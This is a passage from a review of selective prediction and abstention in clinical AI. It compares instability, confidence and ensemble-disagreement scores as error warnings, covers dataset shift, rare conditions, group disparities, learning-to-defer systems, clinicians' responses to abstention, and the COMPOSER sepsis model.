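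In the reported results, DEGRE reduced AURC by an average of 68.2% compared with the ensemble's confidence after temperature scaling. Other baselines included dropout variance, two ways of recalibrating the probabilities, two detectors of unfamiliar images, and a score based on training dynamics. The table gives the AURC with five networks for the six collections that have detailed results.

| Collection | Confidence | Dropout variance | Training dynamics | DEGRE |
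|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-QU-Ex (chest X-ray) | 0.0009 | 0.0029 | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| SARS-CoV-2 (CT) | 0.0058 | 0.0066 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 |
| Intracranial hemorrhage (CT) | 0.0221 | 0.0287 | 0.0221 | 0.0043 |
| Head CT hemorrhage | 0.0334 | 0.0306 | 0.0372 | 0.0089 |
| Brain tumor (MRI) | 0.0003 | 0.0013 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Brain cancer (MRI) | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

DEGRE had the lowest AURC in every row, tying once with training dynamics. But about 90% of the total improvement over confidence in this table came from the two hemorrhage collections, and judging by the rejection rates, the head CT test set had only about 30 images. On that set, DEGRE rejected two images and the confidence rule rejected five, so DEGRE required three fewer reviews, but each apparently left two errors among the images it accepted.

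Disagreement is also a doubtful explanation for DEGRE's gain. The abstract equates disagreement with variance, but the paper's formula is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which does not measure disagreement. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a hemorrhage, this entropy depends only on the ensemble's confidence and adds no information. If the software follows the formula, the large gains on hemorrhage must come from something else, perhaps from the gate learning that errors were more common at particular confidence levels.

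A simpler test in the same paper combined confidence and disagreement by a fixed formula. This lowered AURC from 0.0334 to 0.0282 on head CT but raised it from 0.0058 to 0.0081 on SARS-CoV-2. Nguyen Hong and colleagues conclude that the combination has to be learned. Learning it requires examples of errors, but an ensemble that is 99% accurate makes only about ten errors on 1,000 held-out images.

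### What to test before use

The most important comparison is with plain confidence at the same coverage. If confidence also flags 200 of the 1,000 cases and finds 50 errors, the reruns have added computation without finding more errors. The two rules may still find different errors, so the developer should count the errors that each rule alone finds. If instability finds 15 that confidence misses, and confidence finds 20 that instability misses, the difference between 15 and 20 could easily be chance, but combining the rules might be worth trying.

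Abstention rules based on flip rate and on confidence should also be compared using the same number of model runs. If the flip rate uses twenty runs, the confidence score should come from the prediction averaged over those twenty. Both scores should be tested on how well they rank the same set of predictions by risk of error, so that any accuracy gained from averaging is not mistaken for a better warning signal.

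Developers should run the final test on cases they have not used for anything else. Gogulapati used a separate set of images for each step, which included training the network, selecting its best version, computing typical class members, fitting the combined scores, calibrating the cut-offs and testing the result. A developer using flip rates should also choose the perturbations, their strength and the number of runs before looking at the test set.

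*RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) provides a way to report flip rates for a whole model before a hospital uses it. It calculates the share of patients whose decision changes under each perturbation, then averages these shares. The model passes if the 95% confidence interval for the average is entirely below 5% and fails if the interval is entirely above 5%. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. Bellibatlu acknowledges that no study has linked the 5% limit to patient harm and advises users to set their own.

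Bellibatlu estimates that about 1,500 patients are enough to detect a one-percentage-point departure from 5% with 80% power. The standard formula for a yes-or-no outcome gives about 3,700, although averaging over several perturbations can reduce that number.

A model with an AUROC of 0.961 failed a test on 2,000 simulated patients, with an average flip rate of 6.4%. Two of the four perturbations added random noise at different strengths, and the other two raised every patient's age by 5% and 6%. Bellibatlu intends the age changes to imitate differences in how hospitals record age, but a 5% increase adds almost four years to a 75-year-old's age, which could legitimately change the patient's risk.

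A model for predicting hospital readmission among people with diabetes easily passed the stability test, with an average flip rate of 0.04%, although its AUROC was only 0.636. On average, each perturbation changed the decision for about 8 of the 19,899 patients in the test set. A rule that abstained on those patients would have accepted nearly all of the model's errors.

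## When does stability stop being a useful warning?

A developer measures how well instability predicts errors for one model on one set of patients. This link can weaken when the model is used at another hospital, can be weaker for some patients than for others, and may disappear if the developer trains the model to be stable.

### A thyroid model on a second dataset

Most thyroid nodules are benign, and doctors use ultrasound to decide which ones need a needle biopsy. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Prediction Using Deep Ensembles for ROI-Based Thyroid Nodule Ultrasound Classification*, trained five networks with different random seeds to recognize cancer in 5,000 ultrasound images. Their system first uses mutual information to measure how much the five networks disagree about an image, and sends the image to a radiologist if the disagreement is too high. For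 the remaining images, it averages the five predicted risks. It suggests no biopsy if the average is very low, recommends a biopsy if it is high, and sends anything in between to the radiologist.

Sadib and colleagues chose the cut-offs using images set aside for that purpose, aiming for at least 98% of the "no biopsy" nodules to be benign and at least 95% of the "biopsy" nodules to be malignant. In cross-validation, with the gate set to let 80% of images through, the system sent 31% for review.

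They then trained a final ensemble on the same collection, froze it together with its calibration and cut-offs, and applied it to 614 images from a second collection. The AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.938 in the first collection, and the average calibration error rose from about 1 percentage point to 19.

The planned external test sent 83.7% of the images for review, but it used a stricter gate, set to let only 50% of the original images through. At the 80% gate, which allows a fair comparison with the internal result, the review rate doubled from 31% to 63%.

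| Result at the 80% gate | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for review | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| "No biopsy" | 8.9% | 1.0% |
| "Biopsy" | 60.0% | 36.0% |
| Malignant share of "biopsy" images | 95.1% | 62.4% |
| Malignant images given "no biopsy" | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 |

Some of this change comes from the mix of images rather than the model's performance. In the first collection, 71% of the images were malignant, compared with 38% in the second. The system sent about 20% of malignant images and 60% of benign ones for review in the first collection. At those rates, the second collection's mix alone would have raised the review rate to about 44% and lowered the malignant share of "biopsy" images to about 83%. The researchers also cropped the images differently in the two collections, which may explain some of the remaining deterioration. The internal results may also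 be inflated, because the first collection has no patient identifiers and images of one patient could have ended up in both the training and the test data.

### Is a surge in referrals a safe failure?

The surge did prevent missed cancers. If the ensemble had classified all 614 images with a 50% threshold, it would have called 42 malignant nodules benign. The system sent all 42 to a radiologist, who would have read them anyway without the system. A hospital would also notice the surge quickly, without waiting for diagnoses. If it expected to review about 16 of the first 50 images and had to review 32, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

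But the zero missed cancers in the table are based on only six "no biopsy" suggestions. With so few, the true share of cancers among images given that suggestion could be as high as 39%.

The system also kept making recommendations, and many were wrong. At the 80% gate it answered for 227 images and recommended a biopsy for 83 benign nodules, an error rate of 37%, compared with 33% if it had classified every image. Abstention raised the error rate slightly because the system withheld nearly all of the ensemble's benign predictions, 84% of which were correct. The gate and cut-offs still helped a little with malignant predictions. About 55% of all malignant predictions were correct, compared with 62% of those accepted at the 80% gate and 77% at the stricter one.

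So the failure was fairly safe for patients with cancer, as long as enough radiologists were available. A department that had planned for 31 reviews per 100 images would have had twice as many, and patients with benign nodules would still have received unnecessary biopsy recommendations. The sensible response to such a surge is to stop using the recommendations until someone has checked the cut-offs on local patients.

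Even before the move, confidence was a better warning than disagreement. In the first collection, disagreement had an AURC of 0.045, compared with 0.031 for the confidence of the averaged prediction and 0.032 for the confidence of a single network. Sadib and colleagues kept disagreement as the main score because they had set out to study it, and they say that it was not superior. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) cites a similar result, in which simple uncertainty from one model beat an ensemble when a chest X-ray model moved to another dataset.

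#### When the ranking itself breaks down

Sending more cases for review helps little if the model's errors aren't among them. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Mardhani, 2026) added a final layer to a network pretrained on retinal photographs. The layer was designed to become less certain about unfamiliar images. On 366 photographs from the dataset used to develop it, the model missed three patients who needed referral, and deferring the most uncertain 20% of cases caught all three.

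Mardhani then applied the same model, unchanged, to a second dataset, where it missed 616 of about 844 patients who needed referral. Deferring the most uncertain 20% of cases still left 519 of them undetected. Deferring 20% at random would have left about 493, so the doubt score was slightly worse than chance at finding missed patients. The score was the entropy of one model's prediction, not disagreement between reruns. Because Mardhani set the share of deferred cases at 20%, the test does not show whether a fixed cut-off on the score would have caused a surge in deferrals that staff could notice.

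Training on local data gave better results. Mardhani fitted a different final layer to the second dataset. This layer draws its weights at random from a learned distribution, so repeated runs can disagree. The model missed 129 patients without deferral. Deferring 20% of patients reduced this to 72 when they were selected by confidence and to 83 when they were selected by mutual information.

A hospital could also keep the model and reset only the cut-offs, which takes far fewer labeled cases. Shafie and colleagues did this when they moved two breast-screening models to a second dataset. The models had almost the same AUROC there, about 0.72, but only one met the target of detecting 98% of cancers. New cut-offs can correct a surge like the one in the thyroid study. They would not have fixed Mardhani's first model, because moving a cut-off doesn't change how the model ranks patients.

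### Rare conditions

An uncertainty score can work for common conditions and fail for rare ones in the same hospital. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tests models that predict which of 25 conditions intensive-care patients have, using their records, their chest X-rays or both. The models abstained when the entropy of the predicted probability was high. This score comes from a single model, so the study tests a form of confidence rather than stability.

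MedFuse, the model examined most closely, combines records and X-rays. Across the 25 conditions, its AUROC averaged 0.739 when it answered for every patient, but 0.705 when also averaged over different levels of abstention. The results differed widely between conditions.

| Condition | Share of training patients | AUROC, all patients | AUROC, averaged over levels of abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
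| Acute cerebrovascular disease, such as stroke | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Congestive heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| Lipid disorders | 41% | 0.696 | 0.766 |

Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to miscalibration by class, where class means whether the patient has the condition. MedFuse's overall calibration error was about 2 percentage points, but it averaged 49 points among patients who had the condition. Conditions with a larger error among these patients tended to have worse results under abstention. Two other models that combine records with X-rays showed the same pattern.

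Part of the 49-point error would occur even with perfect calibration. If 8% of patients have a condition and a model gives everyone a risk of 8%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but it is 92% confident that each patient is free of the condition and is wrong about every patient who has it.

Abstention can also lower the AUROC while reducing the error rate. Suppose 80 of 1,000 patients have had a stroke. A model gives 100 patients a risk of 40%, and 40 of them have had a stroke. It gives the other 900 the same risk of about 4%, and the remaining 40 stroke patients are in this group. With a 50% threshold, the model classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong for 8% of patients. Entropy is highest for the 100 patients at 40%, so the model abstains on them first. The error rate among the rest falls to 4.4%, but the AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.50 because everyone who remains has the same score.

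Abstention helps in this example by sending half of the stroke patients to a clinician. The model is confidently wrong about the other half, and a doctor who used the accepted scores to decide whom to examine first would do no better than chance. A flip rate would probably behave similarly at this threshold, since a prediction of 40% crosses 50% much more easily than a prediction of 4%.

Giving extra weight to the rarer positive cases during training raised MedFuse's average AUROC under abstention from 0.705 to 0.764. But the overall calibration error more than doubled, and the gains for individual conditions were rarely statistically significant.

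### Groups that abstention leaves behind

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested abstention on five datasets and showed that it can widen gaps between groups. One dataset consisted of 156,848 chest X-rays labeled for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a network can learn to recognize the tube instead of the fluid. It then tends to miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may not yet have been treated.

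Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On the chest X-rays, accuracy for the group the models classified least accurately sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, it fell steadily because the models' most confident predictions for that group were wrong. Jones and colleagues mainly used ordinary confidence, but they found similar results with Monte Carlo dropout, so measuring stability did not avoid the problem.

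They explain the pattern with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero. The table shows the effect on three invented groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The model abstains when its confidence is below 1. (Confidence here is on a log-odds scale, so it can be greater than 1.)

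| Mean margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 62% | 71% | 34% |
| −0.3 | 38% | 29% | 34% |

Abstention helps the first group most, although it was already the best served. In the third group, most of the confident predictions are wrong, so removing the doubtful ones lowers accuracy. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would see an improvement if the first group was large enough.

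Jones and colleagues reduced the problem by training models to reach similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. The method requires developers to know which group each training patient belongs to. If the groups are defined by something like a chest tube, someone first has to realize that it matters.

#### When the record mentions the patient's identity

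A single sentence about the patient can change both a language model's answer and the agreement among its repeated answers. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, gave nine models 2,364 questions from American medical licensing exams. They added a sentence stating the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both, which should not have affected the answer. As in *Mind the Gap*, they drew ten answers to each version with the options reshuffled and converted the entropy of the answers into a confidence score from 0 to 100. This score measures sample consistency directly, unlike the entropy in the intensive-care study.

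The table gives changes in points relative to the original question for four of the models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy change, "heterosexual" | Accuracy change, "homosexual" | Confidence change, "homosexual" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% | −2.7 | −7.2 | −5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.3% | −1.7 | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.4% | −1.4 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.3 |

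Describing the patient as heterosexual also lowered accuracy slightly, so some of the loss may come from adding any sentence. The loss was larger for "homosexual" in all four models. In three of them, confidence also fell, which would have given some warning under a rule that defers low-agreement answers. GPT-4.1 mini lost three points of accuracy but almost no confidence. With the same cut-off, it would have deferred about as many of these patients as before and given wrong answers for more of them.

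Testoni and Calixto emphasize the Brier score, which worsened by 6% for GPT-5.1 and by 32% for OpenBioLLM-70B when the added sentence contained the word "homosexual". That score also worsens when a model makes more errors, so these figures do not separate damage to the warning from lost accuracy.

In one of their examples, GPT-5.1 had to identify the cause of kidney failure in a man with cirrhosis, without multiple-choice options. It correctly named the liver disease when the text described him as heterosexual, but when the text described him as homosexual, it named a kidney disease caused by HIV. Nothing in the case supported that diagnosis, yet the model's confidence remained high. Asking the same question again would mostly have repeated the mistake, while deleting the sentence about his orientation first would have exposed it. A developer therefore has to perturb the input to catch this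 kind of error.

### Training a model to be stable

Developers can also try to remove instability instead of using it as a warning. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, first train 200 neural networks on bootstrap samples. They then train one final network on the original data and penalize it for departing from the others. If *f*(*x*) is the final network's predicted risk for patient *x* and *f*ₘ(*x*) is the prediction of bootstrap network *m*, the training minimizes

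Loss = error on the training data + λ × average of |log *f*ₘ(*x*) − log *f*(*x*)|

The average covers all training patients and 100 bootstrap networks drawn from the 200. A larger λ pulls the final network closer to the ensemble. Matijevic and Yau tested the method on GUSTO-I, 4,434 people from the Framingham study of heart disease, and SUPPORT, a study of 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients. The table shows the average distance between predictions and the median of the bootstrap networks.

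| Dataset | Ordinary network | Regularized network |
|---|---|---|
| GUSTO-I | 5.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Framingham | 8.8 points | 5.7 points |
| SUPPORT | 9.2 points | 7.1 points |

The AUROC hardly changed. Averaging the 200 networks made predictions even more stable, but Matijevic and Yau prefer a single network because the members of an ensemble can rely on different predictors, which makes the average hard to explain. In the Framingham data, blood pressure was the most important predictor in some networks and among the least important in others.

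These results are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because the penalty targets almost exactly what the table measures. Matijevic and Yau did not attempt the kind of test Riley and Collins recommend, which would repeat the whole procedure on 200 new samples and require training about 40,000 bootstrap networks.

The ordinary network for GUSTO-I was also an unusual baseline. If it had been typical of the bootstrap networks, about 5% of its predictions would have differed significantly from the bootstrap median. The share was 6% in simulated data but 87% in GUSTO-I, so the ordinary network apparently differed from the bootstrap networks in some systematic way. Part of the improvement may come from removing this difference.

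#### Fewer arbitrary predictions, or fewer warnings?

If the method works as intended, patients' treatment depends less on which people happened to be in the training data. Their estimated risks are also closer to the truth on average, provided the bootstrap networks are not biased. A doctor can also explain one stable estimate more easily than a range of conflicting ones.

However, a penalty for disagreement never compares the prediction with the patient's outcome, so it also pushes the network toward errors that most of the bootstrap networks share. Suppose an ordinary model is unstable for 100 of 1,000 patients. For each of these 100, 60% of retrained models agree on an answer, and that answer is correct for 60 of the 100 patients. A single model would be wrong about 48 of these patients on average. A model trained to follow the majority would be wrong about only 40, but its predictions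 for all 100 would be stable.

The stable model makes eight fewer errors than the unstable one, so it is the better choice if nobody would have reviewed these cases. Abstention can reverse the comparison. When the model was unstable, an abstention rule based on the flip rate would have sent all 100 patients to a clinician, including the 48 it misclassified. After the training, the same rule accepts all 100 predictions, and 40 errors reach patients without a warning. If clinicians would have corrected more than eight of the 48 errors without introducing new ones, the unstable model with deferral leads to fewer mistakes.

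Matijevic and Yau compared stability, AUROC and the importance of predictors, but did not test how well the remaining instability identified errors. The closest evidence comes from Cooper and colleagues, whose ensemble of ensembles made more errors on accepted cases than their simpler version. That result supports the concern but doesn't settle it, because the ensemble's stability came from averaging rather than from a penalty during training.

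A direct test would train the same network with and without the penalty, then compare how well flip rates rank each version's errors, both at the same coverage and at a cut-off fixed beforehand. It should also count the errors among patients whose predictions never flip.

The concern is greater when developers reward consistency across rewordings, because a model can achieve it by ignoring the patient's data. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) cites work by Sadanandan and Behzadan on making medical vision-language models more consistent in this way. *Consistent but Dangerous* (2026) uses a set of 861 chest X-ray questions, 81% of which have the correct answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly stable and 81% accurate without using the image. Its accuracy would be about 50% on that study's balanced set of 98 questions.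 Kolbeinsson and colleagues' results suggest that prompt optimization carries a similar risk. Developers who train for consistency should therefore also check that the answer changes when they swap the image for one that shows something different.

A hospital using Matijevic and Yau's method could keep the warning. Training the final network leaves the 200 bootstrap networks unchanged, so the spread of their predictions for a new patient is as informative as before. The hospital could show doctors the stable estimate and use that spread to decide when to abstain, although it would have to store the bootstrap networks and run them for every patient.

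## Does handing unstable cases to clinicians improve care?

Deferral reduces total errors only if clinicians make fewer errors than the model on the deferred cases. In the example with 1,000 held-out cases, a cut-off at a flip rate of 0.20 withholds 200 predictions, 50 of them wrong. If clinicians err on 20% of those 200 cases, they make 40 errors instead of the model's 50, and the total falls from 100 to 90. If they err on 25%, the total stays at 100, and at 30% it rises to 110. Selective risk is 6.25% at all three clinician error rates because it excludes the deferred cases.

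Clinicians may well struggle with the same cases as the model, as Ayhan and colleagues found with retinal photographs. The table adds invented results for clinicians to the earlier example, in which the clinicians err on 40 of the 200 deferred cases, or 20%.

| Flip rate | Cases | Model's errors | Clinicians' errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 24 | 60 |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 200 | 26 | 28 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 120 | 24 | 26 |
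| 0.35 or more | 80 | 26 | 14 |

Deferring only the 80 least stable cases would leave 88 errors in total, two fewer than deferring 200 cases with the cut-off at 0.20. This is because clinicians do slightly worse than the model on the other 120 cases, shown in the third row. To find this better cut-off, a developer needs clinicians' answers to the same held-out cases as well as the model's errors.

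### Learning who is better at which cases

Methods that use such a comparison are called learning to defer. The possible gain depends on how often the person or the model is right when the other is wrong. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) give figures for judging whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras showed an animal. Individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and a model 97.2%. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have reached 99.4%.

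Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) developed CoDoC, a system that learns at which confidence scores clinicians do better than a diagnostic model. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC works with a finished model that nobody can modify. It learns from a tuning set that contains the model's confidence score, the true diagnosis and the clinicians' decision for each case.

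Take a score *z* so low that the model would call every patient with that score healthy. The model then misses all the ill patients at *z* and correctly clears all the healthy ones. Clinicians can only gain on the ill and lose on the healthy, so deferral is worthwhile if

λ × *f*₁(*z*) × *c*₁(*z*) > (1 − λ) × *f*₀(*z*) × *c*₀(*z*)

Here *f*₁ and *f*₀ describe how common the score is among ill and healthy patients, *c*₁ is the share of the ill whom clinicians detect, and *c*₀ is the share of the healthy whom they wrongly flag. The weight λ sets how much sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) counts relative to specificity. For scores above the model's threshold, the gains and losses are reversed. Because tuning sets contain few ill patients, CoDoC smooths these quantities over neighboring scores. With fewer than about 1,000 tuning cases, this worked better than searching directly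 for the best cut-offs.

The table gives sensitivity and specificity, in that order, for four of the tests.

| Screening task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, UK, two readers | 67.6%, 96.1% | 64.9%, 93.9% | 68.3%, 96.9% |
| Breast cancer, US, one reader | 96.7%, 84.5% | 86.7%, 70.0% | 96.7%, 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis, third commercial model | 89.4%, 62.4% | 89.7%, 62.7% | 89.2%, 67.7% |
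| Tuberculosis, fifth commercial model | 89.4%, 62.4% | 92.8%, 69.1% | 91.8%, 71.7% |

In the American test, the model was much worse than the radiologists, yet the combination had a higher specificity than either and matched the radiologists' sensitivity. The sensitivities in that row rest on only about 30 cancers. The British test is larger, with 25,856 women and 414 cancers. (The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives than two readers, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.)

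Two of the five commercial tuberculosis models were already clearly better than the radiologists, and CoDoC did not significantly improve on them. Dvijotham and colleagues then gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test data and allowing up to ten separate score ranges for deferral. Even so, it barely beat those two models, so no rule based on their confidence scores could have helped much. A flip rate could help only if it identified cases where radiologists were better and that the confidence score missed.

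*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (2025) found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the model was better at diagnosing early liver fibrosis. Splitting the cases between them reduced the number of assessments radiologists made by 74 to 92%. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added a measure of the model's uncertainty to a learned deferral rule. For fluid around the lung, the new rule deferred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

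The CoDoC results come from simulations. Dvijotham and colleagues combined the models' outputs with decisions that clinicians had already made. Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop the system, describes the settings as hypothetical. The results depend on the assumption that clinicians who receive a deferred case decide as they would have without a model.

### How people respond when a model abstains

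Bondi and colleagues tested that assumption with the wildlife photographs. Each participant judged 80 images that the model had deferred, 20 under each of four conditions: no message, only a notice that the model had deferred, only the model's prediction, or both the notice and the prediction. Participants did best when they saw only the notice. The researchers had chosen images on which the model was right half the time, no better than guessing. The notice may have prompted people to look more carefully.

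Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023), in *Know What Not To Know*, asked 108 members of the public to decide whether short phrases described a laptop or a jacket. On ambiguous phrases, accuracy was 69% in the group given no suggestions, 76% in the group given correct ones and 42% in the group given wrong ones. Wrong suggestions therefore lowered accuracy far more than correct ones raised it, and 56% of the people given wrong suggestions said they had not been influenced by them.

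These figures give a rough idea of when to withhold a prediction. If a share *a* of the suggestions is correct, showing them all should give an accuracy of about 76*a* + 42(1 − *a*) percent, which equals the 69% accuracy without suggestions when *a* is 79%. On the 200 deferred cases in the example, the model is right 75% of the time, so showing its predictions would give about 67.5%, slightly below the 69% expected from hiding them. The estimate assumes that people react to a mixture of good and bad suggestions as they did to each kind alone, but they might learn to ignore a source that is often wrong.

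Clinicians reacted less favorably to abstention. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden inability to breathe adequately. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none. The clinicians treated three patients without a model and then six with one. For those six, one randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions, while the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the predictions that were probably wrong. The table covers only the treatment decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong or the abstaining version withheld it.

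| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The model's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the model had abstained | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention removed the extra overtreatment that the wrong predictions had caused, but none of the extra undertreatment. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations for the remaining undertreatment. Some clinicians may have read "defers to you" as a sign that the disease was absent, although everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The diagnoses still on the screen may also have come to mind more easily than the hidden one. The second explanation would not apply to Bondi and colleagues' task, which had only one question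 per image.

Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between abstention and no model, but clinicians missed significantly more treatments under abstention. All the clinicians treated the patients without a model first, so fatigue could explain part of the increase. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher under abstention than without a model among the 181 clinicians who had never used such software at work, but only 2 points higher among the 78 who had. Training might help, but the experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, and the study was too small to compare the groups formally.

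A similar effect could cancel the benefit in the 1,000-case example. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians made the wrong decision 38% of the time without a model and 45% of the time after it abstained. If the same seven-point rise raised their error rate on the 200 deferred cases from 20% to 27%, they would make 54 errors instead of 40. That would bring the total across all 1,000 cases to 104, more than if the model had answered every case. This is only an illustration, because the study's cases were harder and the seven-point difference could be due to chance.

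### Errors among the predictions the model keeps

In the same example, the 800 accepted predictions include 50 errors. Suppose a clinician also reviews those cases and would normally correct 20 of the errors. If the clinician is less careful because there is no warning, and corrects only 10, the 10 extra missed errors cancel out the gain from deferral.

People can trust a confident system too much. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) describes a study in which showing the software's certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but worsened them when that certainty was high. A radiologist in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained, "The software will never say that it doesn’t know." Abstention would address that complaint, but staff might then assume that any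 answer the software does give is correct.

The experiments on abstention could not test for this, because the abstaining system in both the clinicians' study and the laptop-and-jacket study withheld every wrong prediction, leaving no errors for people to accept. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. A rule based on flip rates would probably withhold many more correct predictions and show some wrong ones. Papenmeier and colleagues found that participants rated the abstaining system as no less competent or trustworthy than the others, so abstaining may do little harm to a system's credibility.

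### Review load and delay

Deferral adds work compared with a model that works alone, but it can save work where clinicians already read every case. In the British breast-screening simulation, CoDoC with two readers reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The cases left for radiologists would be harder than average, so reading time would probably fall by a smaller proportion than the number of readings.

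Delay can grow much faster than the number of referrals. Suppose a clinic examines ten thyroid nodules an hour and its radiologist can review seven referrals an hour. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random reading times,

Average time until a review is finished = 1 / (reviews possible per hour − referrals per hour)

Sadib and colleagues' thyroid system sent 31% of images for review on its original dataset and 63% on the second. Doubling referrals from 3.1 to 6.3 an hour increases the average time to finish a review from 15 minutes to 86. The longer wait may not matter for a patient with a thyroid nodule, but it could for one with a severe infection.

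### A sepsis model that can decline to predict

The strongest evidence from actual use comes from COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it abstains. The network condenses a patient's measurements into a short numerical summary and compares it with stored summaries of patients with and without sepsis. If the new summary differs too much from the stored ones, COMPOSER returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

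This signal measures how unfamiliar the input is, not how unstable the prediction is. A mistyped temperature can make a patient look unlike anyone in the training data, yet every rerun may return the same high risk. A patient who resembles hundreds of others can still have an unstable prediction if the estimated risk is close to the threshold.

In emergency departments, COMPOSER abstained on 14 to 16% of time windows for patients without sepsis and 7 to 10% of those for patients with sepsis. At an outside hospital's emergency department, it produced 78% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than a simpler network, but the share of alarms that were correct hardly changed (13.4% compared with 13.0%). Either alarms were counted differently for the false-alarm rate and the share of correct alarms, or the number of correct alarms fell almost as steeply as the number of false ones.

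Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied the model COMPOSER in two emergency departments at UC San Diego, where nurses saw an alert when a patient's risk of sepsis was high. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 23 months before the departments began using the model in December 2022 with 1,152 from the five months after.

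| Outcome | Before | Expected afterwards without COMPOSER | Observed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended early care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

Boussina and colleagues report a 1.9-point reduction in mortality (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), which corresponds to 22 lives. Mortality fell only 0.8 points from the earlier period. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. A rise is plausible because the months after the change were mostly winter, when patients with sepsis tend to do worse, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on that forecast.

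The improvement in early care supports the result because it is one way the alerts could have saved lives. Nurses said they would notify a doctor at once after about 55% of alerts, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. The extra work was small, at about 1.65 alerts per nurse per month. However, mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study also did not randomize patients or measure harm to people without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

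Even if the whole benefit is real, the study does not show how much of it came from abstention. The hospitals introduced the alert and the "indeterminate" category together, and no group received a version of COMPOSER that always answered. An indeterminate result apparently produced no alert, so the system abstained without deferring the patient to anyone. Shashikumar and colleagues had acknowledged that it was unclear how staff should treat these patients differently from those at low risk. They suggested separating the cases, for example by the amount of missing data, so that staff could order more laboratory tests where these would help.

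No study covered so far has tested prospectively whether deferring patients with unstable predictions improves their care. A convincing trial would randomly assign clinicians or hospital units to a model that always gives a prediction, one that defers when its confidence is low, or one that defers when its predictions are unstable. The two deferring models would defer the same share of cases. The trial would measure the combined errors of clinicians and model, including errors on cases the model did not defer, and how long patients waited.

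### What to tell clinicians and patients

A hospital can also show the prediction together with its uncertainty. Riley and colleagues want the uncertainty of every risk model's estimates to be available, at least to clinicians and the people who evaluate the model. CRASH, an online tool for traumatic brain injury, already shows it. For one hypothetical patient, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval of 48 to 69%. IMPACT, another tool for the same kind of injury, gives only a single figure.

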